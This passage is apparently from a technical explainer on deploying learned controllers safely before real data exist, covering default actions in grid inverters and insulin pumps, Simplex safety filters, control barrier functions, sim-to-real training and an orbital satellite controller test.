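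By May 2025, NERC had counted more than 15,000 megawatts of unexpected losses in major events since 2016. In *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025), an alert at its highest level, NERC acknowledged that owners were not following its voluntary advice, that planning studies had not predicted these events, and that its own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. It instructed owners to check for unintended changes after each software update, because an update can reset an inverter's controls to their factory values. The warehouse operator faces the same risk, since an update could replace the default action the operator approved for the cart with the factory setting.

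The alert carried no penalties. Two months later, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a binding standard, PRC-029-1. According to FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), the standard requires inverter-based plants to stay connected and keep operating through specified disturbances, and it restricts momentary cessation. Older plants can get exemptions if their hardware cannot comply. i2X FIRST's *Public Meeting Notes* (2026) give the standard's effective date as 1 October 2026, a little over ten years after the Blue Cut fire.

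### The first doses of insulin

An automated insulin pump also has to start working before it has data. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin of their own and can become dangerously ill within hours without it, but too much can make them lose consciousness even sooner. The pump receives a glucose reading every five minutes from a sensor under the skin and adjusts its delivery. On the first day, though, it has no record of how this person responds to insulin, and two people of the same weight may need very different doses.

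The iLet insulin pump, made by Beta Bionics, calculates its first doses from body weight alone and then corrects them using the wearer's glucose readings. Wearers announce a meal and indicate whether it is about their usual size, smaller or larger, without counting carbohydrates. The background dose can change with each new reading, but meal doses adapt more slowly because there is less data to learn from, with only seven breakfasts in the first week compared with 2,016 glucose readings.

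The Omnipod 5, a disposable pump that sticks to the skin for up to three days, begins with more information. A new user enters the background insulin rates that a doctor has prescribed, and the software estimates the daily total from them. When the user changes the pump, the next one estimates the total from recorded deliveries instead, if it has at least 48 hours of them. Even before then, the software can raise or lower the delivery every five minutes. If the sensor signal drops out, the pump delivers the lower of its own background rate and the prescribed one. That default needs no glucose reading, and if one of the two rates is too high, the other caps the delivery.

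Makers test such rules on simulated patients first, and the later trials in people are reassuring up to a point. In the iLet's main trial, published by the Bionic Pancreas Research Group in 2022, 219 people used the pump for 13 weeks and 107 continued their usual care. Pump users spent no more time than the others with glucose below 54 milligrams per decilitre, a seriously low level. They had more severe episodes of low glucose, at 17.7 per 100 person-years against 10.8, but so few occurred that chance could explain the difference. Brown and colleagues tested the Omnipod 5 for three months in a 2021 study without a control group. The typical share of time below 70 milligrams per decilitre fell from 2.0% to 1.1% among adults and teenagers but hardly changed among children.

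These averages are weak evidence about the first few days, which are a small part of the trial. Suppose a pump's users normally spend 0.3% of their time with seriously low blood glucose, and that this triples to 0.9% during the first three days. The average over 13 weeks rises from 0.30% to just 0.32%. A trial could easily miss that rise, even though someone at home with a new pump would face three times the usual risk on those nights. To judge a starting dose, doctors need separate results for the first days, especially for people whose insulin needs are far from what their weight suggests.

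### Tests for a default

These cases suggest five questions for the cart's operator to ask before the first run.

The default should be an action the cart can reach from every state it is likely to be in. Stopping meets this condition only if the cart always leaves itself enough room. With one metre of clear floor ahead and braking of 2 metres per second squared, it must go no faster than √(2 × 2 × 1), or 2 metres per second. The default therefore limits how the learned controller may drive even while everything is working. The likely states also include those that follow an accident. Cruise's pullover might have worked after the side impact that the software had diagnosed, but no pullover was safe with a person under the car.

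Some default actions work only for a limited time. A brake that needs power can hold a cart only until the battery runs out. Data centres switch to batteries when the grid's voltage dips, but these can run the computers only through a brief disturbance or until a diesel generator starts. For defaults like these, the operator needs to plan the next step and check that whatever triggered the default won't also prevent that step.

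The default action should not depend on the information that is missing. The cart's stopping distance meets this test if it is calculated from the worst plausible grip rather than the average, and if the range of plausible grip is right. The inverters at Blue Cut failed the test because their emergency response relied on an instantaneous reading of the voltage wave, which a fault distorts. Body weight is a crude guide to a first insulin dose, but it does better on this test because anyone can measure it accurately before the pump delivers any insulin.

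Testing one cart cannot show what happens if every cart takes the default action at once. Forty carts that all stop when the warehouse's wireless network fails may block every aisle, including the ones that people need to get out. A larger example occurred in Virginia on 22 July 2026, when a 230-kilovolt line failed and data centres that had been drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to their own backup supplies. According to PJM, the region's grid operator, losing so much demand disturbed the voltage again, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid. Demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts in all, the largest event of its kind that PJM has seen. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

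Power Magazine argues that nobody had chosen a wrong setting. For a single data centre, switching to a battery costs almost nothing and losing a rack of computers is very expensive, so a sensitive threshold for switching makes sense. The industry then copied designs from site to site, and the sites began to react together. Variety would help, for example by having carts wait slightly different times before stopping, but only where waiting is safe. Otherwise the operator has to limit how many carts can be in the same situation at once.

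The last consideration is whether the operator can undo the default action, and how quickly. Some of the inverters that tripped in 2017 had to be reset by hand, and they stayed off for an average of 81 minutes after a fault that lasted a fraction of a second. In an earlier incident in the data-centre region, on 10 July 2024, many sites were set to switch to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute, and to stay on it until staff switched them back. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how repeated automatic attempts to reconnect a damaged line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours.

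A slower return to normal operation is sometimes better. Large loads that reconnect together can disturb the grid again, so NERC advises operators to agree in advance on how fast the loads may reconnect. After a crash, the cart should probably wait until someone has looked underneath it. An insulin pump that has given too little can give more an hour later, but nobody can remove a dose already under the skin. This is a strong reason for the first doses to err on the low side.

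## Overriding the learned controller with a safety filter

A *safety filter* is a layer between the learned controller and the motors that determines when the default policy takes over. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that could leave the machine without a safe way out. Braking whenever the network does something unusual would leave the cart parked for much of the day, while braking only when it is about to touch a shelf would be too late.

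### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper titled "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. In the cart, the first is a simple braking program that engineers have verified, and the second is the learned network. Each control cycle has four steps:

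1. The network proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the cart's position and speed after that command.
3. If full braking from the predicted state would still stop the cart short of every obstacle, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the monitor discards the command and the braking program takes over, while there is still room to stop.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares the use of a monitor and backup controller to sorting a list. Nobody needs to verify a fast, complicated sorting program if a simple check can confirm that its output is in order and a slow, proven program can take over when the check fails. There is often no way to tell whether a control command is correct, but the monitor only needs to check that the backup could cope with the resulting state.

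*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes overriding a learned controller with a safety filter as separating capability from authority. This is useful at first deployment because the backup can have a long operating record when the learned controller has none. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new control software and a secondary controller derived from the 747's. The 747's controller had been in use for over 25 years. He argues that the new software should fly the aircraft only within the limits where the old controller could keep it stable.

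For this to work, Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it still works under every fault the designers have allowed for. If the cart's network and filter share a processor, a network that takes too much processor time could delay the brakes.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The F-16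 version of Auto GCAS has only this one manoeuvre. The system continually predicts the path the manoeuvre would produce, and starts the manoeuvre when that path would enter a safety buffer above the mapped terrain.

Because the filter makes no assumptions about the controller it supervises, engineers don't have to verify the filter again after retraining the network. The cart's record of clean runs no longer applies after each retraining, but the filter's guarantee still holds. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, even with a filter in place.

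The designers also have to decide when the network gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design as one in which the backup keeps control permanently, and proposes a version that can return control to the network and retrain it online to make it safer. The system in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also switches back once it is safe and stable. If the cart switches back the moment the danger passes, it may brake and release many times a second, which wears out the brakes. A *latched* filter avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as a complete stop or a reset by a person.

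### States with a way out

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that break no rule now from states that are safe. For safe states, engineers need an *invariant set*. A set of states is invariant under a controller if a machine that enters the set stays in it while that controller is in charge.

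For a cart that brakes with deceleration b, one such set contains every combination of speed v and clear distance d for which the stopping distance, v²/(2b), is at most d. Full braking keeps the cart in this set because every 10 centimetres it rolls forward shortens both the clear distance and the stopping distance by 10 centimetres. If the floor has enough grip for the cart to brake harder than b, the stopping distance shrinks faster. A Simplex filter therefore only has to prevent the network from driving the cart out of the set.

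### What ignorance costs the cart

The real cart also needs time to react. Suppose that 0.2 seconds pass between a laser reading and the moment the brakes start to work, and that the nearest obstacle is 5 metres ahead. The cart covers 0.2v metres before it starts to slow, so the filter has to enforce

0.2v + v²/(2b) ≤ 5

The largest permitted speed is about 4.1 metres per second with the worst braking in the operator's range, b = 2. If test stops later show that b is at least 4, the limit rises to about 5.6. Along a 50-metre aisle where the laser never detects more than 5 metres of clear floor, the cart takes 12.2 seconds at the first limit and 9.0 at the second. The floor and brakes are the same in both cases, so the cart takes about three seconds longer per aisle only because the operator doesn't yet know how good they are.

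A faster computer would help much less. With b = 2, eliminating the delay would raise the limit only to 4.5 metres per second. The data must also support 4 as a lower bound on b, because an average of 4 could include stops at 2.5.

The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the network is accelerating the cart at 1 metre per second squared, the cart gains 0.2 metres per second before the brakes respond, so the filter has to allow for the higher speed.

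### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully. A *control barrier function* intervenes gradually. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but more slowly the less of it is left. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not shrink at all, so the machine cannot cross.

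For the cart, h = d − v²/(2b) is the distance that would be left over after a full stop. If u is the cart's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and the condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With b = 2, α = 1 per second, an obstacle 5 metres ahead and no delay, the network may accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared when moving at 2 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, it must brake by at least 0.17 metres per second squared, and at 4 by at least 1.5. The rule never requires more than full braking, which it reaches when h is zero. A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 5, the network could still accelerate a little at 4 metres per second.

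The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the network's proposal. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that this correction can require little computation, using a "safety layer", a simpler relative of the barrier function that predicts only one step ahead. The layer assumes that an action changes a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, in proportion to the action's size, and that at most one constraint matters at a time. The smallest sufficient correction then takes three lines of code. In four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, the layer prevented every violation, while penalizing the controller for approaching the boundaries did not.

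The layer first had to learn how actions affect the signals, using 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. These episodes ended whenever the simulated object broke a constraint, so the clean record covers only what happened after this training. With less varied data, in which each episode repeated a single random action, the model's predictions were more accurate but the layer was worse at preventing violations. An operator with years of smooth, repetitive driving logs might have the same problem.

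A true barrier function is hard to use because h is hard to find. The cart's state has two variables, and its h can be derived with school physics. For complex machines, Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers may find only a set much smaller than the true safe one. Some methods compute the set on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points, but a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables needs 10³⁴.

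### Looking ahead during operation

The other two methods need only a small invariant set, such as "standing still, clear of obstacles", rather than a description of the whole safe set in advance. In each cycle, they check whether the machine can still reach that small set.

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a plan of, say, 20 actions that begins as close as possible to the network's proposal, meets every constraint and ends in the small invariant set. The cart carries out the first action, and the filter searches again. If a later search fails or takes too long, the cart follows the rest of the last successful plan, which still ends safely if the model is right.

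*Model predictive shielding* tests only one escape plan, the backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes how the filter simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup for a fixed number of further steps. If the simulated machine stays safe and reaches the invariant set, the filter allows the action. Suppose the cart decides every 0.2 seconds and its brakes respond immediately. It is moving at 4 metres per second with 5 metres clear. Holding speed for one step takes 0.8 metres and then braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 4, for a total of 4.8, so the filter allows it. At the next step only 4.2 metres are clear and holding speed would again require 4.8, so the backup brakes and the cart stops with 20 centimetres left.

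The simulation has to be long enough to reach the end of the manoeuvre. This stop takes two seconds, so if the filter simulated only one second, the cart would still be moving at the end and the filter would reject a safe action. But longer simulations take more computing time and let errors in the model build up.

| Method | What engineers must supply | Work in each cycle | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
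| Control barrier function | A suitable h and the equations of motion | A formula or a small optimization | Depends on h, and often high for complex machines |
| Predictive safety filter | A model with limits on its error, and a small invariant set | A search over whole sequences of actions | Lowest, because any escape counts |
| Model predictive shielding | A model, a backup policy, and a set in which that policy stays | One simulated run of the backup | Higher, because only the backup's escape counts |

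Suppose a stalled truck blocks the cart's lane and the lane beside it is empty. A shield whose backup is braking and a barrier function based on stopping distance both make the cart slow down. A predictive filter may find that the cart can swerve instead and let it keep its speed. This advantage is doubtful on the first day, because a simple backup relies on fewer unmeasured quantities. The swerve depends on sideways grip, which nobody has measured either.

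The original form of model predictive shielding assumes a known, deterministic model, and the backup controller usually has to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

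A filter can also be too cautious to be useful. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started to recover when they felt they had to. The designers of Auto GCAS concluded that pilots would not find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The cart's staff could likewise disable a filter that repeatedly stops it for shadows.

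### Filters that learn their own model

Each of these filters needs a model of the machine, and at a cold start that model may be missing or wrong. Goodall's method learns one during operation using a Gaussian process, which attaches an error estimate to each prediction. The filter simulates the backup and surrounds each predicted state with a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. It permits the network's action only if every region lies inside the safe area and the last one is also inside the invariant set. Where data are scarce, the regions are larger and less likely to fit, so the backup takes over more often.

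The filtered controller had some violations early in training, because the error estimates were still unreliable, but by the end it had none in any of the ten simulated tasks. This weakness matters most at a cold start, since the guarantee assumes well-calibrated error estimates and the filter needs data from the machine to calibrate them.

With a simulated hopping robot, the filter overrode the network at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the maximum reward for doing so, but the network contributed nothing. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the backup and the size of its invariant set. Engineers must supply both before learning starts. For this robot, they derived the backup from the simulator's dynamics, but they would not have such exact information about a real machine on its first day.

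*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* explicitly trains its safety filter to avoid uncertainty. Its model is a group of neural networks whose predictions tend to differ where training data is scarce. The filter trains inside this model and receives a reward for each step on which the state is safe and the prediction is certain enough. It receives a large penalty if either condition fails, and a smaller penalty discourages it from ruling out more actions than necessary. The filtered controller then collects real data, the model improves, and the region where the filter lets the controller operate grows.

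In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and of a walking robot, the method reduced failures by at least a factor of 100 compared with three other methods. On the pole task, it failed at most once per training run, even though the goal lay far outside the initial data. These counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which for the walker meant the 4 million unprotected interactions already mentioned. The walker's performance later levelled off, probably because the method was slow to expand the certain region in a space with so many variables. The filter is itself a trained network, so these experiments support its safety but don't prove it.

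### The controller underneath

A filter's command reaches the wheels through another controller, the cart's motor electronics. If the electronics take 0.3 seconds longer than expected to apply the brakes, the total delay is 0.5 seconds, and the safe speed on the worst floor falls from 4.1 to 3.6 metres per second. A filter set for 4.1 would then let the cart go too fast, even if the floor were exactly as the operator assumed.

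Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) studied this dependence in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, using a simulated quadrotor (a four-propeller drone). They trained a policy on a simplified drone that tilts instantly to any commanded angle. In the full simulation, a lower-level controller produces the tilt with a lag. Their method uses safety constraints during training and no filter during flight, but a filter that relies on a lower-level controller has the same problem.

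They prove that the drone stays safe for the whole flight with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here δ is the failure probability allowed in the simplified model, and the last term accounts for imperfect tilting. That term grows with the initial tilt error e₀ and with D, a limit on the total expected change in the commanded tilt. The constant L measures how strongly tilt errors affect the drone's motion, and β measures how much new error each change of command adds. The constant α, unrelated to the one in the barrier function, is the share of the error left after each step. The value of 1/(1 − α) is 2 if half the error is left and 10 if 90% is left.

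In the test, the drone had to reach a target on the edge of the permitted area. Rabiei and colleagues varied how quickly the lower-level controller responded and how well it damped oscillations, with 100 starting conditions per setting. Failures occurred only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of at most 0.6). The evidence that the other settings are safe is weaker, because by the rule of three, 100 flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

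The cart's operator therefore needs to test the brakes through the same electronics that the filter will use, and to repeat the test after any change to those electronics.

### Where a filter fails on the first day

The assumed range for b may be wrong. On the oily floor, where the true deceleration is 1.5, a cart travelling at the 4.1 limit needs 6.4 metres to stop and hits the shelf at about 2 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is void when the real machine differs significantly from its model, and they recommend planning for a range of models. The operator did so, but the range was too narrow. A better remedy is to start with slow test stops, as Saligrama's vehicle does. From 1 metre per second, the cart stops within 3 metres even if the deceleration is only 0.2. The filter can then compare each stop with its prediction and lower the limit if the cart brakes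 worse than expected. This will detect a floor that is slippery everywhere, but it won't detect an isolated patch of oil that the cart has yet to cross.

A bad sensor can make a filter unsafe even if the filter's model is perfect. If shrink-wrap makes the laser report 8 metres of clear floor instead of 5, the filter permits 5.3 metres per second, and on the worst floor the cart hits the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues describe software checks for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. A reading of 8 metres would pass these checks, so the cart also needs a second sensor that shrink-wrap affects differently. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if one of its supporting systems has failed, since bad navigation data could make it pull the aircraft towards the ground. That makes sense when a pilot can take over, but a driverless cart should stop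 when a supporting system fails.

Goodall's proof of the guarantee also requires the machine to start inside the invariant set, so switching on the filter in a speeding cart may already be too late. The operator can fully avoid this problem by enabling the network only when the cart is standing still with clear floor around it, but this isn't possible with an aircraft. If a machine is outside the set, the backup should still act at full strength, because the real floor may be better than the worst case used in the calculation.

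The hardest failures to prevent come from hazards that nobody included in the filter. The cart's filter accounts for shelves, but a hard stop could throw a badly stacked pallet onto someone standing nearby. To address this kind of problem, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. For example, the automatic pull-up may not start during landing or aerial refuelling, but somebody had to think of those exceptions. Once someone has identified a hazard, adding it can be simple. If a person could step out from between shelves 2 metres ahead, the same formula with 2 in place of 5 limits the cart to about 2.5 metres per second near the gaps. The filter offers no protection against hazards it still omits, so the operator has to rely on low speeds and empty aisles.

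## Training in simulation and acting without real data

A filter can stop the cart's network from driving into a shelf, but the cart won't deliver any pallets if the filter constantly overrides the network. The network has to drive reasonably well from the start, before the operator has any data from the warehouse to train it on. Engineers therefore train it in a simulator, freeze its weights and run it on the real cart, which researchers call *zero-shot transfer*.

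In training, the network drives a simulated cart, the simulator scores each run, and a training program adjusts the weights so that commands leading to good scores become more likely. If every simulated floor allows a deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, the network can learn to start braking about 1.3 metres from a shelf when the cart is moving at 3 metres per second. On a real floor that allows only 3 metres per second squared, the cart needs 1.5 metres to stop, so it hits the shelf.

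### Domain randomization

*Domain randomization* is the usual remedy. It trains the network on many simulated versions of the machine instead of one:

1. Engineers list the physical quantities they are unsure of and choose a range for each. For the cart, these might be braking between 2 and 5, loads of up to 500 kilograms and a few centimetres of laser error.
2. The simulator draws a value at random from each range and builds a cart with those values. It does this for thousands of carts in parallel.
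3. The network drives all of these carts without receiving the drawn values as input.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over all the carts, while keeping the average cost within the budget.
5. The simulator makes new draws, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving.

The network learns one way of driving that works on most of the simulated floors, but it may not work on the real one. Suppose the cart approaches a shelf at 3 metres per second and is allowed an average of 0.01 collisions per run. If every braking value between 2 and 5 is equally likely, the network can wait until the cart is 2.22 metres away to brake, because that is far enough on the 99% of floors with braking of at least 2.03. On a real floor with braking of 2, the cart needs 2.25 metres, so every run ends in a gentle collision. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives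 this averaging as one of two reasons why domain randomization can underestimate the real cost. The other is the limited precision of any simulator.

Good results over the whole range do not prove that the network will work on a floor outside it. Two networks can drive identically on every floor from 2 to 5 and differently at 1.5, so simulated runs inside the range cannot distinguish them. The network may still cope with the oily floor, but confirming that requires a test on such a floor.

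The operator could extend the simulated range of braking deceleration down to 0.2 metres per second squared, but a network that cannot detect which floor it is on would then have to drive slowly enough for the worst floor everywhere. With 5 metres clear, it could drive at most 1.4 metres per second, compared with 4.5 when the worst braking is 2. No range of braking values covers hazards missing from the simulator, such as a pallet that slides off.

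### Penalizing disagreement

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a safety margin where the simulated machines behave differently from one another. It rests on an inequality:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average gap

The gap is the average distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, over the situations the policy encounters. L measures how much a small change in state affects future cost. The fraction γ/(1 − γ) accounts for small errors that build up over a long run. It is large because the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, it equals 99.

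Nobody can measure the gap between simulation and reality before the first real run, so SPiDR estimates it from how much different simulation models disagree. At each step of a simulated run, it predicts the next state from the current state and action under several other randomly drawn models. It adds up the variances of these predictions, multiplies the sum by a constant λ and adds the result to the cost. The run then continues under its original model, and the rest of the training stays the same.

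Suppose the four models of the cart have maximum decelerations of 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second squared. After 0.2 seconds of full braking from 3 metres per second, their predicted speeds are 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0, with a variance of 0.05. If the network requests a deceleration of only 1, which is possible on every floor, all four models predict 2.8 and the variance is zero. The penalty therefore favours braking early and gently. The cart then needs 4.5 metres to stop, but it would also stop in time on the oily floor, which none of the models included.

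The weakness is that models can agree because they share the same error. If none of them allows the pallet to slide, the penalty for a sharp swerve won't reflect the risk of throwing the pallet off. As and colleagues prove that a policy within the penalized budget in simulation will also stay within the real budget, provided the penalty is at least as large as the true gap term. That condition can't be checked on the first day because there is no operating data yet.

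The hardware results are encouraging. The team tested each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR met it on both. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. In a separate simulated test, the "real" car had physical effects that the training simulator lacked, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit. This suggests that general caution can protect against some effects missing from the simulator, though it doesn't show which ones. The hardware trials were also few, and ten trials of one policy without a fall rule out only fall rates above about 26%.

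### Inferring the machine from its recent behaviour

A network that could identify the floor it was on would not have to drive so cautiously on good floors. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built such a controller for the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, trains two networks entirely in simulation.

The first network, the base policy, learns to walk using the true values of 17 quantities, such as friction, payload and motor strength, which only a simulator can provide. It receives them compressed into eight numbers. The second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It can do this because the same command moves a leg differently on ice or under a heavy load. On the real robot, the base policy issues 100 commands a second, and the module updates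 its estimate ten times a second.

In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for ordinary domain randomization and 76.2% for a policy that received the true values. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90% of runs. It also carried 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although the training loads went up to only 6 kilograms. A policy can evidently work well outside its training range, but Kumar and colleagues learned this by testing the real robot with the heavier load.

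When the robot is switched on, the module does not yet have the half-second of movement history it needs, and the paper's main text does not say what it uses instead. If the module starts with the robot, its first four updates use an incomplete history and the fifth uses all 50 entries. The robot trained to walk at up to 0.35 metres per second, so it would move less than 18 centimetres in that half-second, but it could still fall.

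Kumar and colleagues' work offers two pieces of indirect evidence about those first steps. During training, the module began with random weights, and the simulated robot walked using its poor estimates. The module then learned from the resulting stumbles, which probably helps with a poor first estimate. When they switched the module off completely, the real robot could still walk on a wooden floor, but with more than 8 kilograms on its back it mostly stayed upright without moving forward. In simulation, the success rate fell to 52.1%. It therefore seems sensible to start on a flat floor with no load. But this test removed the estimate, and an estimate computed from a window of zeros could be worse than none.

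A full window can also be uninformative. On the oily sheet, the module's estimate changed only after the robot began to slip, about two seconds into the run.

Engineers can test startup separately in simulation by clearing the memory exactly as the real software does at switch-on, varying the floor and the load, and keeping a separate count of failures in the first second. Otherwise those failures are easy to miss, because half a second is only 5% of a ten-second training episode. A simple standing controller could hold the real robot still while the memory fills, and the robot could then take its first steps slowly.

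### A satellite controller trained on the ground

This problem is smaller when the controller uses a shorter history. The satellite controller LeLaR runs once a second and uses only the current readings, the previous ones and its last command, so its history is complete after one second. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LeLaR* as the first AI-based controller to turn a satellite successfully in orbit.

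The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and went into orbit in January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels, small flywheels inside its body. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

The team trained the controller entirely in simulation, varying the orbit and the satellite's moment of inertia, which is its resistance to being turned. They varied the moment of inertia by up to 15% in either direction on each axis. This was a generous range, since their final estimate differed from the design drawings by at most 2.5%.

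To measure the sensor noise, the team put a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and cooled it. They then switched off the pumps and coolers, which cause vibration and magnetic interference, and recorded the sensors as the copy warmed up. They cut the recordings into 60-second pieces, each about as long as a manoeuvre. The spread of the pieces' averages set the size of the bias, a constant error that the simulator drew once per manoeuvre. The remaining scatter set the size of the random noise, which the simulator drew at every step. The team enlarged both by 20% to be safe.

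The first test took place on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was in radio range and the team could command it live. The manoeuvre began at 10:43:24 UTC. The satellite had settled after 114 seconds. The team defined settling as keeping the error below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds. The error then stayed below 0.7 degrees for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

### The Safety Cage

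For that first flight, the wheels were held to much lower speeds and accelerations than in training. The simulated wheels could reach 16,400 revolutions per minute (rpm) and accelerate by 336 rpm per second. In orbit, the software capped two wheels at 1,000 rpm and the third at 500 rpm, and limited acceleration to 50 rpm per second. It reduced any larger command to the limit, which had never happened in training. The team soon raised the speed limits to 1,500, 1,500 and 700 rpm, and the acceleration limit to 100 rpm per second.

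These limits are part of the team's Safety Cage, a set of rules and checks. Capping the wheels also limits how fast they can turn the satellite. The paper's figures for the wheels and the satellite's inertia imply that, if everything starts at rest, a wheel at its first limit turns the satellite at about 8 degrees per second end over end, or 17 around its long axis. At the relaxed limits, these speeds rise to 12 and 24.

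A separate program, the Cage, runs in parallel with the controller and shuts it down at once if the satellite's actual rotation exceeds 20 degrees per second on any axis. The satellite then drifts. The wheels switch off later, and a person must reset the system before another test. Faster spinning could strain the flexible antennas and disrupt communication, but drifting is safe because solar panels on every long side charge the battery even while the satellite tumbles. The Cage can therefore wait until a limit is crossed, whereas the cart's filter has to predict a collision. The Cage never had to intervene, so the flights did not test the shutdown.

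The controller that flew in October had trained with no limit on rotation, so a large turn could have triggered a shutdown. The team retrained it with the new wheel limits and a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. They also doubled the training steps and included larger disturbances. This version, called the "flight agent", flew in December.

### Comparison with the existing controller

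InnoCube already had a conventional proportional-derivative controller, which corrects in proportion to the pointing error and the speed of rotation. The team commanded the same series of turns with both:

| Test | Flight agent settled within 1 degree | Existing controller settled within 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
| The same turn, seven times | 7 of 7, in 44 to 96 seconds | 3 of 7, in 66 to 74 seconds |
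| Six different turns | 6 of 6, in 52 to 124 seconds | 2 of 6, in 78 and 134 seconds |

The existing controller settled on every turn when the team relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees for the first test and 2 degrees for the second. The tests don't show that learned control is better in general, because engineers had tuned the existing controller by hand for a mission that never needed accuracy better than 17 degrees, and had not retuned it since launch. The learned controller was trained to get within 1 degree. The true pointing errors are also uncertain, because both results depend on the satellite's gyroscopes, with no star tracker to check them.

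Comparing simulation with orbit is more useful for judging a cold start. When Djebko and colleagues simulated the seven repeated turns, the satellite settled in 34 seconds on average, but in orbit it took 66. Its accuracy after settling was similar, so the simulation predicted the final error well but not how long the turn would take. For a cart, an error of that size in stopping time would cause collisions.

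The wheels account for at least part of the delay, and they behaved in several ways that the simulator did not include. After the system switched them on, each wheel could go up to about 20 seconds without responding to commands, and the three did not always start together. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes failed to respond for several seconds. Its measured speed could also jump, in one case by 185 rpm, with no effect on the satellite's motion.

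### What the team already knew about the satellite

The learned controller was new in October 2025, but the satellite had been in orbit for nine months and was already using another controller. The team had already used the satellite's telemetry to correct the simulator. They refined the moments of inertia and found that the satellite was unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's magnetic field kept twisting it. During training, they then simulated partly cancelling this magnetism.

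They also estimated the gyroscope errors, the largest of which was 0.76 degrees per second. The satellite calculates its orientation by adding up gyroscope readings, so without correction, the estimate would have drifted by 87 degrees during the 114-second manoeuvre. A controller on a newly launched satellite would not have had these corrections.

The wheel faults are a fairer test of zero-shot transfer because the team deliberately left them out of the simulator, and the controller still handled them. But the flights do not support the conclusion in the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) that AI can be "reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". The paper describes 15 manoeuvres by the flight agent, all successful, which rules out only failure rates above about 18% at 95% confidence. A controller failure also would not have endangered the satellite, which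 could tumble safely.

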